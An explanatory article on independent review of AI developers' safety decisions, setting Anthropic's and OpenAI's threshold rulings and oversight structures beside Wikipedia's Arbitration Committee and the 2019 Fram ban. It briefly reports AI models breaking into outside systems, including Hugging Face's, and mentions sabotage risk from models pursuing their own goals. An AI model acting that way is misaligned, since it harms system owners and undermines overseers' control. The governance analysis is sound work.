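# Independent Review Bodies for AI Developers' Safety-Enforcement Decisions

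## What it means to review a safety decision

AI developers write safety rules that set what people may do with a model and how dangerous a model may become before the developer must add protections or hold it back. A safety-enforcement decision applies those rules to a particular case, whether it concerns a user, a model or a developer. An independent review body is a panel outside the company that re-examines such decisions when someone disputes them. Wikipedia's editors and American stockbrokers have had review bodies for years, but most AI developers have not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of its safety arguments, and calls its own attempt an experiment.

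The most familiar safety-enforcement decision is a ban. For example, a developer closes an account because it believes the user wrote malware with the model, and the user replies that he was testing his employer's defences.

A developer also decides whether its own models have crossed a danger threshold and whether to release, restrict or pause them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest level of cyberattack capability in its rules, and it paused part of the work on the model.

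Finally, an industry body can act against a developer. FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, can fine or expel a member firm. An AI counterpart has so far only been proposed.

Who checks these decisions became a pressing question in 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for how such evaluators should work.

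### Finding, rule and remedy

A safety decision combines a factual claim (the safety finding), a rule, and a remedy (what the decision-maker does as a result). People can accept two of these and dispute the third, so it helps to examine each part of a real decision separately.

*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an announcement that can easily be separated into a finding, a rule and a remedy. The finding was that Astra had performed too well in preliminary tests for OpenAI to rule out the "critical" level. The rule was the definition of that level, which a model reaches if it can discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The remedy was to pause any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements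 and to increase monitoring. OpenAI stressed at the time that it had not yet classified the model as critical.

A security researcher might dispute the finding, arguing that the tests were too easy to show much about well-defended targets. Someone else might accept the test results but ask why "cannot rule out" should have the same effect as "has reached". That dispute is about the rule, specifically who bears the burden of doubt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A third critic might accept both the finding and the rule but still think that a partial pause was too little, or too much.

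Anthropic's ruling on another model shows that a safety decision's remedy doesn't always depend on its finding. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. Because this report was something close to the required remedy, a critic who proved the determination wrong would have gained rather little.

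Two weeks later the rule changed. The old threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the line if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Doubled speed means two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, then a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. This is different from researchers becoming twice as productive because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. Readers of the version that took effect in February pointed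 out that its wording was ambiguous on this point, and Anthropic clarified it in April. Under the ambiguous wording, two honest reviewers with identical measurements could have reached opposite rulings by reading one word differently, and further testing of the model would not have resolved their disagreement.

### Who decides now

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, which is the company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. After colleagues criticise the draft, it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that follow from it. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no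 financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors' models already pose. The same two people also propose policy changes for the board's approval, and the officer interprets the policy in doubtful cases.

It is less clear what the trust could do about a decision it disliked. It elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it elected, but it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, adds that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, and that the board has a safety and risk committee, currently with two members. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi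 interprets the company's stock-market filing as allowing founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, sets out this process. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* describes the committee as independent and names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware later allowed OpenAI to restructure, they legally required directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the twenty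 concessions that the two officials obtained.

Parts of this chain are changing. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That month, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders are badly placed to judge the team's findings if they cannot agree on whether it still exists.

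These two companies are probably among the easier to describe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies had written down, so actual practice may be better or worse.

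An outsider can distrust such a system without suspecting anyone of lying, because the developer loses money and time when a model is ruled too dangerous, and the people who make that ruling work for the developer. Anthropic has more or less conceded the point. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one reason the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 was that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. The new policy dropped the implied promise to pause, which weakens that incentive but also makes a bad finding less consequential. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy favourably on balance, but they still describe the company as "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to withhold.

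Developers do sometimes rule against their commercial interest. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post from OpenAI, reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This is evidence that internal processes can constrain a developer. It is weaker evidence about decisions to clear a model, because outsiders hear about the models a company holds back but have little means of checking the ones it clears. OpenAI says its threshold rulings rest on a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. That may well be the only sensible way to make them, but outsiders cannot check such a judgment by repeating it.

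### Review, evaluation, audit and regulation

Writers on AI safety use these words loosely, and "audit" in particular can cover almost any outside scrutiny. They answer different questions.

OpenAI said that before deploying Astra, it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities. Their results could change OpenAI's finding, but testing a model does not by itself involve ruling on whether the company drew the right conclusion from the tests.

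An audit, in the narrow sense, checks compliance. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the check doesn't cover whether the outcomes were right. A company could pass such a check even if its finding was false, as long as the right people met, read the right documents and followed the steps in the proper order.

Regulation rests on law, such as the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate them, although Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

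Reviewing a safety decision means judging, after it has been made, whether it should stand. The reviewer may use evaluations and audits as evidence, and may or may not have legal authority.

### The parts of a review

Any review procedure must specify who can start a case. A banned user has an obvious interest in the ban and can appeal it. But a decision to release a model may affect almost everyone, and a procedure that let everyone appeal would soon receive more cases than it could handle. Anthropic commits to outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time, but users, rival companies and academics cannot.

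A review also depends on the evidence reviewers can see. Anthropic promises its outside reviewers the full risk report, except for what it must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But documents may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argued that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that access to the staff matters most.

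The standard of review is how much the panel defers to the first decision-maker. Suppose a developer has found that its model cannot automate AI research. A panel that decides afresh judges for itself whether this is true, while a deferential panel asks only whether a reasonable assessor could have believed it on the evidence. Where the evidence is mixed, as Anthropic admitted it was for Opus 4.6, the first panel could easily reject a finding that the second would uphold.

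Courts of appeal commonly defer to the trial court on facts and decide questions of law afresh. They defer because the trial judge heard the witnesses and had no stake in the outcome. An AI developer also has direct knowledge of the evidence, since it ran the tests and knows the model best, but it has a stake in the outcome, so the second reason for deference doesn't apply. A review panel might sensibly defer to the developer on technical details, such as how a test was built, and decide afresh whether the results show that the model is safe enough.

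A panel with several members needs a way to reach a decision. A majority vote always produces an answer if the number of members is odd, but a 3–2 ruling on a technical question mainly shows the public that the experts disagree. Requiring unanimity gives each member a veto. Consensus, as Wikipedia's editors and others practise it, means agreement judged by the weight of the arguments and the breadth of support. An unanswered objection with good evidence can therefore block a consensus even when several unsupported ones might not. But someone has to weigh the arguments, and the losing side may dispute that judgment as well.

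This is one reason why the recorded rationale matters. It gives the reasons for a decision in writing so that others can check, cite and challenge them. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A reviewer with that record knows in advance what kind of new information should reopen the case. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to report publicly on how strong its reasoning is, which of its key claims they reject, if any, and whether its redactions were reasonable. The reviewers cannot disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. If the trust requests a review, though, Anthropic may conduct it in private.

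Review bodies also differ in what they can order. Some can overturn a decision or replace it with their own, while others can only send it back for reconsideration. Anthropic's reviewers can comment and make recommendations, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Any influence the comments have comes from employees and the public reading them.

Last, a procedure needs a rule for whether a decision takes effect while it is under review. A user who wins an appeal against a ban has lost some weeks of access, but if a model turns out to have been too dangerous to release, the harm may be irreversible by the time the panel rules. That is a reason to hold the release during the review, though the developer will answer that a hold lets anyone with a plausible objection delay a product. Anthropic's policy contains no such hold. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment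 within 30 days of receiving a report, and the reports cover models the public is already using. The company says it will try to work toward having the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

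## English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee and its appeals

On English Wikipedia, the volunteers who write the encyclopedia also write most of its rules and enforce them on one another. A sanction normally takes effect at once and stays in force during an appeal. The final appeal is to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers chosen by other editors in annual elections. Its rulings are binding, and it had 15 members in October 2025. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, created the committee in December 2003 to take over disputes he had previously decided himself.

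### From a block to a ban

Suppose a Wikipedia editor keeps adding a claim about a medieval battle, citing a history book that other editors say doesn't support it. They report him, and an administrator, an editor whom the community has entrusted with extra tools, blocks his account from editing. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators block people to prevent damage or disruption, not to punish them. The editor can therefore win an appeal by arguing that the block was a mistake, or by admitting that it was justified and persuading a reviewer that he won't do the same thing again.

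A blocked editor can usually still edit his own talk page, where he posts his unblock request. Other editors, most of them strangers to the dispute, then review his edit log, the reason for the block and the events that led to it. According to Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block, any uninvolved administrator can decide a clear-cut case, perhaps after consulting the administrator who imposed the block. At this stage one volunteer checks another's judgment without a vote, and both can see almost everything the editor did because edits are public.

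If the trouble continues, other editors may propose a ban. A ban is a formal prohibition that can cover the whole site, a single page or a topic such as medieval warfare. Wikipedia's banning policy gives this power to the community acting by consensus, the Arbitration Committee, the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia) and, in certain topic areas, administrators. A community discussion must stay open for at least 24 hours so that a broad range of people can comment, or 72 hours if the proposal is to ban someone from the entire site. Editors can close a site-ban discussion after 24 hours only if there is little opposition and the outcome is already obvious.

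Someone who took no part in the discussion then closes it by reading it, weighing the arguments and recording what consensus, if any, the participants reached. For example, twenty editors might write only that they support the ban, while six others link to the disputed edits and show that the accused had quoted the book correctly. If none of the twenty has an answer, the closer can still find no consensus for a ban. The closer would have to explain that decision, and the twenty would probably complain.

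An editor banned by the community can ask it to reconsider. Wikipedia's banning policy also allows the editor to email the Arbitration Committee if there are serious questions about the validity of the discussion or its closure. To appeal on this ground, the editor must show that something went wrong in how the community reached its decision. It isn't enough that the arbitrators would have decided differently.

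Editors can also manipulate consensus by recruiting friends, because breadth of support carries some weight. In December 2024, the committee indefinitely banned two pro-Palestinian editors and restricted three others for "canvassing", which means alerting selected people to a discussion to influence its outcome. Earlier that year, it had banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign in which one editor urged colleagues to vote to delete or merge an article that called the war in Gaza a genocide. A closer who reads only the discussion may be unable to tell that many of the participants were recruited.

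One kind of community ban requires no discussion. It applies to people who are already indefinitely blocked and repeatedly create new accounts to get around the block. The evidence comes from CheckUser, a tool that lets a small number of vetted editors see technical data about accounts, such as IP addresses. Other editors can't see this data, but the vetted editors must document their findings on Wikipedia before the person counts as banned. People appeal CheckUser blocks in public by default, although the Arbitration Committee may hear an appeal itself if there are compelling reasons for privacy. This is probably the closest thing on Wikipedia to an AI developer's threshold ruling, since a technical finding from confidential data has a consequence fixed in advance.

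### Reviewing the administrator

The blocked editor's friends may care less about getting him unblocked than about establishing that the administrator acted improperly. They can take the block to administrative action review, a page where editors discuss and try to reach consensus on whether a particular use of an administrator's powers was appropriate. The community then either endorses the action or declines to endorse it.

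On Wikipedia's administrative action review talk page (2021), editors argued about how far these reviewers should defer to the administrator. Wugapodes thought that deciding each case afresh would be great "if everyone had the time and energy to do it", but expected better outcomes in practice if reviewers asked only whether the administrator had acted within reasonable discretion.

Another participant wanted to avoid such legal language altogether, because Wikipedia has no body of law that defines it. The participant also pointed out that a block differs from most other things editors review. When editors review the closing of a deletion discussion, they consider only whether the closer read the discussion correctly, not whether the topic deserves an article. A block is the administrator's own action, so there is no earlier discussion to which a reviewer could defer.

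An AI developer's ruling on a model also has one layer, since the company's staff judge the evidence themselves with no public discussion beforehand.

### How the committee hears a case

Any editor can ask the Arbitration Committee to take a case. Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy (2011), the committee can accept or decline any request at its sole discretion, after considering the views of the parties and other interested editors. It mainly takes serious conduct disputes that the community has failed to resolve and matters unsuitable for public discussion. It has no authority over official actions of the Wikimedia Foundation. This limit became important in 2019, when the Foundation banned an administrator.

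In a volunteer community, arbitrators have often already dealt with the people whose cases they hear. An arbitrator should recuse (step aside) if they have a significant conflict of interest, typically personal involvement in the dispute or with one of the parties. Routine past dealings as an editor, administrator or arbitrator don't usually count. An editor who wants an arbitrator to recuse must first ask on the arbitrator's talk page, giving reasons, and can then ask the whole committee to rule. Once voting has begun, the committee refuses such requests except in extraordinary circumstances, which prevents parties from waiting to see how an arbitrator votes before alleging a conflict.

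Recusal doesn't help much if nobody knows who the arbitrators are. In 2007, an arbitrator with the username Essjay resigned after it emerged that he had made false claims about his academic qualifications and career in an interview with The New Yorker. Two years later, another arbitrator, Sam Blacketer, resigned because he had concealed his past editing when he took the role. The committee can suspend or remove a member who repeatedly or grossly fails in their duties if two-thirds of the arbitrators agree.

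The committee begins a case by collecting evidence. Any interested editor can add a statement, and editors should respond to what others say about them, since the committee may otherwise decide without hearing from them. After the first round, editors can post rebuttals and answer the arbitrators' questions. At any point, the committee can issue temporary injunctions that restrict the parties or editors in general until the case closes.

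Arbitrators normally expect evidence to be public. They consider private submissions individually and accept private communications, such as emails and chat logs, only in exceptional circumstances. *Introduction to cases*, part of the Wikipedia Arbitration Committee's party guide, describes a typical exception, in which public edits show enough misconduct to justify a case but posting some of the other evidence would break Wikipedia's rules. The committee has traditionally published a note or summary of that evidence at the end of the evidence phase. The accused then learns roughly what the arbitrators have seen, but may find a summary hard to rebut. An outside panel reviewing an AI developer would face this problem more often, because much of its evidence would be confidential from the start.

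### How the committee votes

The arbitrators' written decision usually contains principles, findings of fact, remedies and enforcement arrangements. In the case of the medieval battle, a principle might be that editors must represent their sources accurately. A finding might be that the editor repeatedly attributed claims to a book that didn't contain them, and a remedy might ban him from writing about medieval warfare. These three parts correspond closely to the rule, finding and remedy in an AI developer's safety decision.

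Arbitrators vote on each proposal separately and sign their votes, so anyone can see when an arbitrator accepted a finding but opposed the ban. A proposal passes if a majority of the active arbitrators who haven't recused support it. If two of the fifteen recuse and two more are inactive, eleven remain, and six votes are enough. Some votes are conditional, for example when an arbitrator supports a topic ban only if a full ban fails. Once there is a majority, a clerk usually notes which proposals have passed and how they interpreted the conditional votes, as explained in the guide's *Final decision and afterwards*.

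Separate votes can produce odd combinations. Suppose six of the eleven arbitrators find that the editor misrepresented the book, and six find that he ignored earlier warnings. Both findings pass 6–5, but the two majorities may have only one arbitrator in common. The other ten each reject at least one finding. If the arbitrators think a ban would be fair only if both findings were true, it fails 10–1, even though the committee has officially adopted both. Outsiders would struggle to understand why without signed votes on each item.

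Wikipedia's editors make most decisions by consensus but have arbitrators vote. This makes sense because most cases reach the committee after the community has failed to agree, and a panel that also needed consensus might fail for the same reason. Arbitrators are also supposed to finish any case they accept, whereas a community discussion can end without a result. Editors also vote on changes to the arbitration policy, which need majority support and at least a hundred votes in favour.

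The committee often deliberates in private, but Wikipedia's arbitration policy requires it to publish detailed reasons for its decisions unless privacy, legal or similar concerns prevent it. Its past decisions aren't binding. The arbitrators typically consider them, but only as far as they remain relevant, because the community's rules and norms change. Anyone relying on an old ruling must show that its reasons still apply.

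Any editor can ask the committee to reconsider or amend a ruling, and the committee can refuse or set a minimum waiting period. Its *Arbitration motion regarding procedures relating to requests for amendment* (2025) gives editors 500 words to explain why a ruling should change, down from 1,000. Editors could appeal the committee's remedies to Jimmy Wales until they abolished that route in 2023. The committee is now the only body that hears appeals against its own rulings, although editors can vote its members out.

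Reconsideration can matter even when the original ruling was sound. In 2009, the committee banned all internet addresses belonging to the Church of Scientology and its associates from editing. It lifted the ban in 2022, citing the lack of disruption in recent years.

### What researchers found

*Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) coded and statistically analysed more than 250 of the committee's decisions. It found that arbitrators generally ignored the content of a dispute and looked at the parties' conduct, and that the remedy they imposed correlated strongly with the type of misconduct they found. Arbitrators issued cautions or probation in 63% of cases, and banned someone from particular articles in 43%, from a subject in 23% and from Wikipedia altogether in 16%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a case can end in several remedies.

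The correlation suggests that the committee treated similar findings similarly. It is weaker evidence that the findings were right, because the arbitrators wrote both the findings and the remedies. A committee that had already decided to ban someone could have written findings severe enough to justify the ban, and the statistics would look much the same. The sample also provides little evidence about the requests that arbitrators declined to hear.

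Hoffman and Mehra concluded that the system does more to remove troublesome editors and bring potentially productive ones back than to make peace between those who are quarrelling. They used this to question a common game-theory model of projects like Wikipedia, the many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by free-riding whatever the others do. They thought the return of sanctioned editors looked more like a coordination game, in which people are willing to follow a common convention but need to know what it is. On this view, a disruptive editor can become a useful one by learning from a ruling what the others expect. A review body therefore has a reason to explain its decisions to the person it sanctions as well as to the public.

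In *Decision Making in the Self-Evolved Collegiate Court* (2017), the sociologist Piotr Konieczny looked for factors that influence the committee's decisions but should have no bearing on them. He found that nationality, activity, experience and a desire to avoid conflict mostly made no difference, but that time constraints did, much more than in conventional courts. This is not very surprising, because arbitrators are unpaid and read long case files in their spare time, but a panel of busy volunteers reviewing complicated technical findings could have the same problem.

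In *Canceling Disputes* (2023), Florian Grisel argues that disputants' social capital, roughly the connections and goodwill they have built up among other editors, affects how arbitration ends. This is compatible with Konieczny's result, because an arbitrator's vote might depend little on his own background but considerably on the disputants' standing. The recusal rule offers limited protection, since routine past dealings, through which editors acquire their reputations, are generally not grounds for recusal. AI researchers often know one another and have worked for the same few companies, so a reviewer could easily give a respected laboratory the benefit of the doubt but deny it to an unknown critic.

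### Conduct and content

The committee can sanction editors for how they argue, but it doesn't rule on content. If editors disagree about who won a battle, for example, arbitrators can suggest ways for the community to settle the question but can't settle it themselves.

The arbitrators do still rule on disputed facts. In June 2015, the committee removed the advanced permissions of a volunteer who had improperly blocked an account, linked its edits to the British politician Grant Shapps and leaked this to The Guardian. Shapps denied that the account was his, and the volunteer stood by his actions. The arbitrators had to decide what the volunteer had done and whether it was justified. The disputed facts they had to settle concerned an editor's behaviour, of which Wikipedia keeps extensive records.

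A dispute in 2023 tested the rule further. The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein had published an essay arguing that a group of committed editors was promoting a distorted version of the history of Jews in Poland, and the committee opened an investigation that March. It confirmed that manipulating sources is a matter of conduct, tightened the already strict limits on sources for the topic, and banned three editors from it.

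To decide whether an editor has manipulated a source, an arbitrator has to compare the source with the article. This is arguably a judgment about content, but a limited one, because the arbitrator checks whether the source supports the sentence and doesn't have to decide whether the source is right. In easy cases, such as an invented quotation, any reader will reach the same answer. It is harder when an editor has quoted a source accurately but omitted the next paragraph, which qualifies the quotation. Whether the omission misleads depends on how important the qualification is, and judging that takes some knowledge of the history.

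The limits on sources go further, because the committee influences what an article can say by deciding what kinds of publication editors may cite, even if it never rules on a single sentence. Someone who agreed with Grabowski and Klein might also feel that the committee had answered the wrong question. The two had complained that articles were false, but the arbitrators sanctioned several people and left other editors to correct the articles.

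In January 2025, the committee decided a case about articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It banned eight editors from the topic for their behaviour, not for the content of their edits. The press described six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. The committee also found that people using multiple accounts were causing significant disruption, and introduced a "balanced editing restriction", which allows a sanctioned editor to devote no more than a third of their edits to the conflict, however accurate those edits are.

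A neutral panel could have produced the same 6–2 split if more of the active editors on one side had broken the rules, or if their opponents had been better at collecting evidence against them, so the split doesn't show that the committee was biased. But the bans could still affect content, because articles change by consensus and eight experienced editors could no longer take part in forming it. The committee didn't rule on who was right about the conflict, but its ruling makes some versions of the articles more likely than others.

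### When the truth is the dispute

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee can stay out of content disputes because other editors keep arguing about the content and can correct an article later, so no arbitrator has to certify it. A contested safety finding has no equivalent process. When a developer announces that its model can't automate AI research and a critic replies that it can, they want someone to review whether the claim is true.

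A panel that copied the committee's rule could ask whether the developer hid results, misdescribed its tests or ignored its own experts, but it could not rule on whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic's annual compliance check already has this limitation.

The Polish case suggests that such a panel could check whether a company's report matches its evidence. Suppose a risk report claims that a model failed 40 of 50 research tasks, but the test records show that staff stopped 25 of the failed runs before the model had used its allotted time. Reviewers could rule that the report misrepresents its evidence without deciding what the model can do, and the company would then have to correct the report or rerun the tests. Reviewers would need access to the records and enough technical knowledge to read them, but not a settled theory of AI risk.

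Cases are harder when the developer has reported everything accurately. Even if the model did fail 40 of 50 tasks in full-length runs, someone has to decide whether ten successes are too many, whether the tasks resemble real research and whether a better prompt would have changed the result. In a case like that of Claude Opus 4.6, a panel that could review only conduct might have found nothing to criticise and left the dispute over the finding unresolved. To resolve it, reviewers would have to judge the science, and winning an election among one's peers is weak evidence that someone can do that.

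## The 2019 Wikimedia Foundation ban and the committee that followed

On 10 June 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation banned Fram, an administrator on English Wikipedia, for a year. It didn't tell him who had complained about him, and neither he nor other editors could see the private evidence. The Arbitration Committee can't overrule the Foundation's official actions, but by the end of September the Foundation had handed it the case. The committee lifted the ban but didn't restore Fram's administrator rights.

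### A ban without an appeal

Fram had already received two emails from Trust and Safety, the Wikimedia Foundation's team for investigating serious misconduct. In replies posted alongside the Foundation's statements on the case, he said the first, in April 2018, warned him about growing hostility in his disputes with other editors and Foundation staff. The second, in March 2019, was a reminder that concerned another editor's articles. The team accepted that he hadn't meant to intimidate her but asked him to leave her work alone. According to Fram, the email announcing the ban cited only one new edit, in which he had vented his frustration with the Arbitration Committee.

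The Foundation told editors that it had acted on complaints from the community, that such investigations usually took about four weeks, and that Fram could not appeal. It later said that the complaints fell under its rule against "harassing and abusing others". The ban covered only English Wikipedia. Fram also lost his administrator rights, and the community could decide whether to restore them when the ban ended.

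Many editors asked why the Foundation hadn't left the case to the arbitrators. The Foundation replied that its privacy rules would have let it give them only "a distillation of the case". It also argued that the arbitrators had been a primary target of Fram's conduct and would have appeared to have a conflict of interest. The same objection applied to the Foundation, because the April 2018 warning had mentioned Fram's conflicts with its staff. The staff who investigated him may never have dealt with him, but outsiders couldn't check that.

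Under Wikipedia's office actions policy, anyone who reverses an official action of the Foundation without permission risks losing their own rights. An administrator called Floquenbeam unblocked Fram anyway. By 12 June, the Foundation had blocked Fram again and removed Floquenbeam's administrator rights for 30 days. Another administrator, Bishonen, then unblocked Fram a second time, and WJBScribe, who had the power to appoint administrators, restored Floquenbeam's rights. These reversals were mostly symbolic. According to *New proposals in aftermath of Fram ban* (2019) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, the ban still applied, and Fram would have been locked out of every Wikimedia site if he had edited. Many administrators resigned (Bri, *Post-Framgate wrap-up*, 2019).

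Part of the trouble was that the sanction was new. Previously, the Foundation could only respond to a case like this by banning someone indefinitely from all its sites. It had introduced shorter, local bans to be less harsh, but a one-year ban from a single Wikipedia looks much like a ban the arbitrators would impose, so editors could easily conclude that the Foundation was taking over the arbitrators' work. Jan Eissfeldt, who managed Trust and Safety, apologised for not explaining the new sanctions better before introducing them, and for not working more closely with the arbitrators.

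Not all the protesters wanted the evidence published. In *Community response to the Wikimedia Foundation's ban of Fram/Archive 10*, a page where editors discussed the ban, one participant who admitted not liking Fram very much promised to accept the ban if the arbitrators, whom the community had chosen, examined the private evidence and found the ban warranted.

### The arbitrators' ruling

The Foundation eventually agreed to this. It gave the arbitrators a redacted version of its file and, according to The Signpost's *Where do we go from here?* (2019), full power to review the ban. They opened the case on 24 July and closed it on 21 September.

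The arbitrators lifted the ban. They also ruled that Fram's behaviour "falls below the standards expected for an administrator" (quoted in *Timeline of English Wikipedia's 'Fram' arbitation case*) and took over the decision to remove his administrator rights. This made the removal a community decision and let Fram ask for his rights back immediately, instead of waiting until 2020 as the Foundation's ban would have required. Bri reports that the ruling also addressed whether sanctions were proportionate and called for private evidence to receive a "commensurate private hearing".

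The same file was too weak for a ban but strong enough to remove Fram as an administrator because the two remedies require different amounts of evidence. Administrators hold power over other editors, so a pattern of heavy-handed behaviour can justify removing one even if it wouldn't justify banning an ordinary editor for a year.

On 26 September, Fram asked the community to make him an administrator again. He withdrew just over 24 hours later, with 109 editors in support and 122 opposed. Many of his opponents cited his temperament and incivility, which anyone could check. However, the argument they cited most often referred to actions whose records Wikipedia had hidden from ordinary users. The community had objected to a decision based on secret evidence, and some of its members were now voting partly on material that most of them couldn't read.

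### Secrecy and the right to answer

The Wikimedia Foundation defended secrecy by arguing that Wikipedia's openness makes complainants unusually easy to identify. Because every edit is public, a link to a single edit may show whom the accused was arguing with. The Foundation said that even naming the offence could let "interested sleuths" work out who was involved. People who expect to be identified may stop reporting harassment, which would protect the worst offenders most.

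Fram's reply illustrates the problem. He published part of the March email, including the name of the editor whose articles he had been asked to avoid. He said he wanted to be open and complete, and that he didn't know who had complained. But his reply gave readers someone to suspect, whether or not she had anything to do with the ban.

Secrecy also left Fram with few ways to defend himself. An accused editor who knows the allegations can explain the context of a rude comment, point out that someone else wrote it, or show that the complainant started the quarrel. Fram could only make general denials. He insisted that he had never contacted an opponent outside Wikipedia and that everything he had done was visible on the site. He also gave the Foundation permission to publish its emails to him in full.

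The public couldn't check the decision either. Fram was a prominent critic of the Foundation and suggested that it had banned him to silence him. The Foundation replied that it investigates people's behaviour and, by default, not the substance of their views. Outsiders could see only that a critic had made some unpleasant comments and been banned, which fitted both accounts. If the Foundation was telling the truth, secrecy hurt it too, because it couldn't produce the evidence that would have cleared it.

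A review body can withhold a complainant's name from the public while disclosing it to the accused. In a 2025 harassment case against a grandmaster, the international chess federation (FIDE) did not name the complainant or witnesses in its published ruling, but its ethics panel and the accused knew who they were, according to FIDE's *CASE6 2025 FINAL DECISION* (2025). This let the accused answer a specific person's account, but it gives less protection to a complainant who mainly fears retaliation by the accused.

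It would sometimes be enough to tell the accused what he allegedly did without saying who reported it. An editor accused of swearing at dozens of newcomers can respond without knowing which of them complained. But if he is accused of following one person around the site for months, the allegation itself identifies that person. Private evidence is therefore hardest to handle fairly in cases like this, where it is most needed.

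### What a redacted file can show

Suppose the Foundation's file on an editor describes twelve incidents, and the reviewers can read about only seven of them. They can check the file's account of those seven against any public edits and the surrounding discussion. They can also decide whether the seven incidents broke the rules and whether together they justify a year's ban. If the file includes the earlier warnings, the reviewers can check whether the editor received them and had time to change his behaviour.

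The reviewers can't tell whether the five hidden incidents are worse than the ones they can see. If the redactions cover the complainants' names, the reviewers also can't question the complainants, discover that three of the complaints came from one person, or check whether a complainant had an old grudge. Even with an unredacted file, they won't know what the investigators left out unless they can question the staff or search other records.

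If the seven visible incidents alone justify the ban, the reviewers can uphold it without seeing the rest. If the seven are minor, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Reviewers who trust the Foundation will assume that the hidden incidents are serious, while those who require proof will ignore them and lift the ban. Fram wrote after the ruling that the case made clear the ban "was not warranted". That fairly describes what the arbitrators decided, but a ruling on a redacted file can't establish that the hidden complaints were false.

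Even honest redaction can mislead, because the most serious harassment is often the easiest to trace to its victim. A careful editor would remove those passages, and the remaining evidence would make the ban look harsher than it was. A redacted AI risk report may instead mislead in the developer's favour, since the passages too dangerous to publish are probably the ones describing what the model can do. In both cases, the organisation under review chooses what to remove. An independent person who has read both versions could at least check whether the redacted one gives a fair impression.

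### The Case Review Committee

The Signpost's *Where do we go from here?* had called for an appeals process and for the accused to know where a complaint came from. In 2020, the Wikimedia Foundation set up the Case Review Committee. The foundation's *Case Review Committee/Charter* provides for appeals but doesn't give the accused a right to know who complained.

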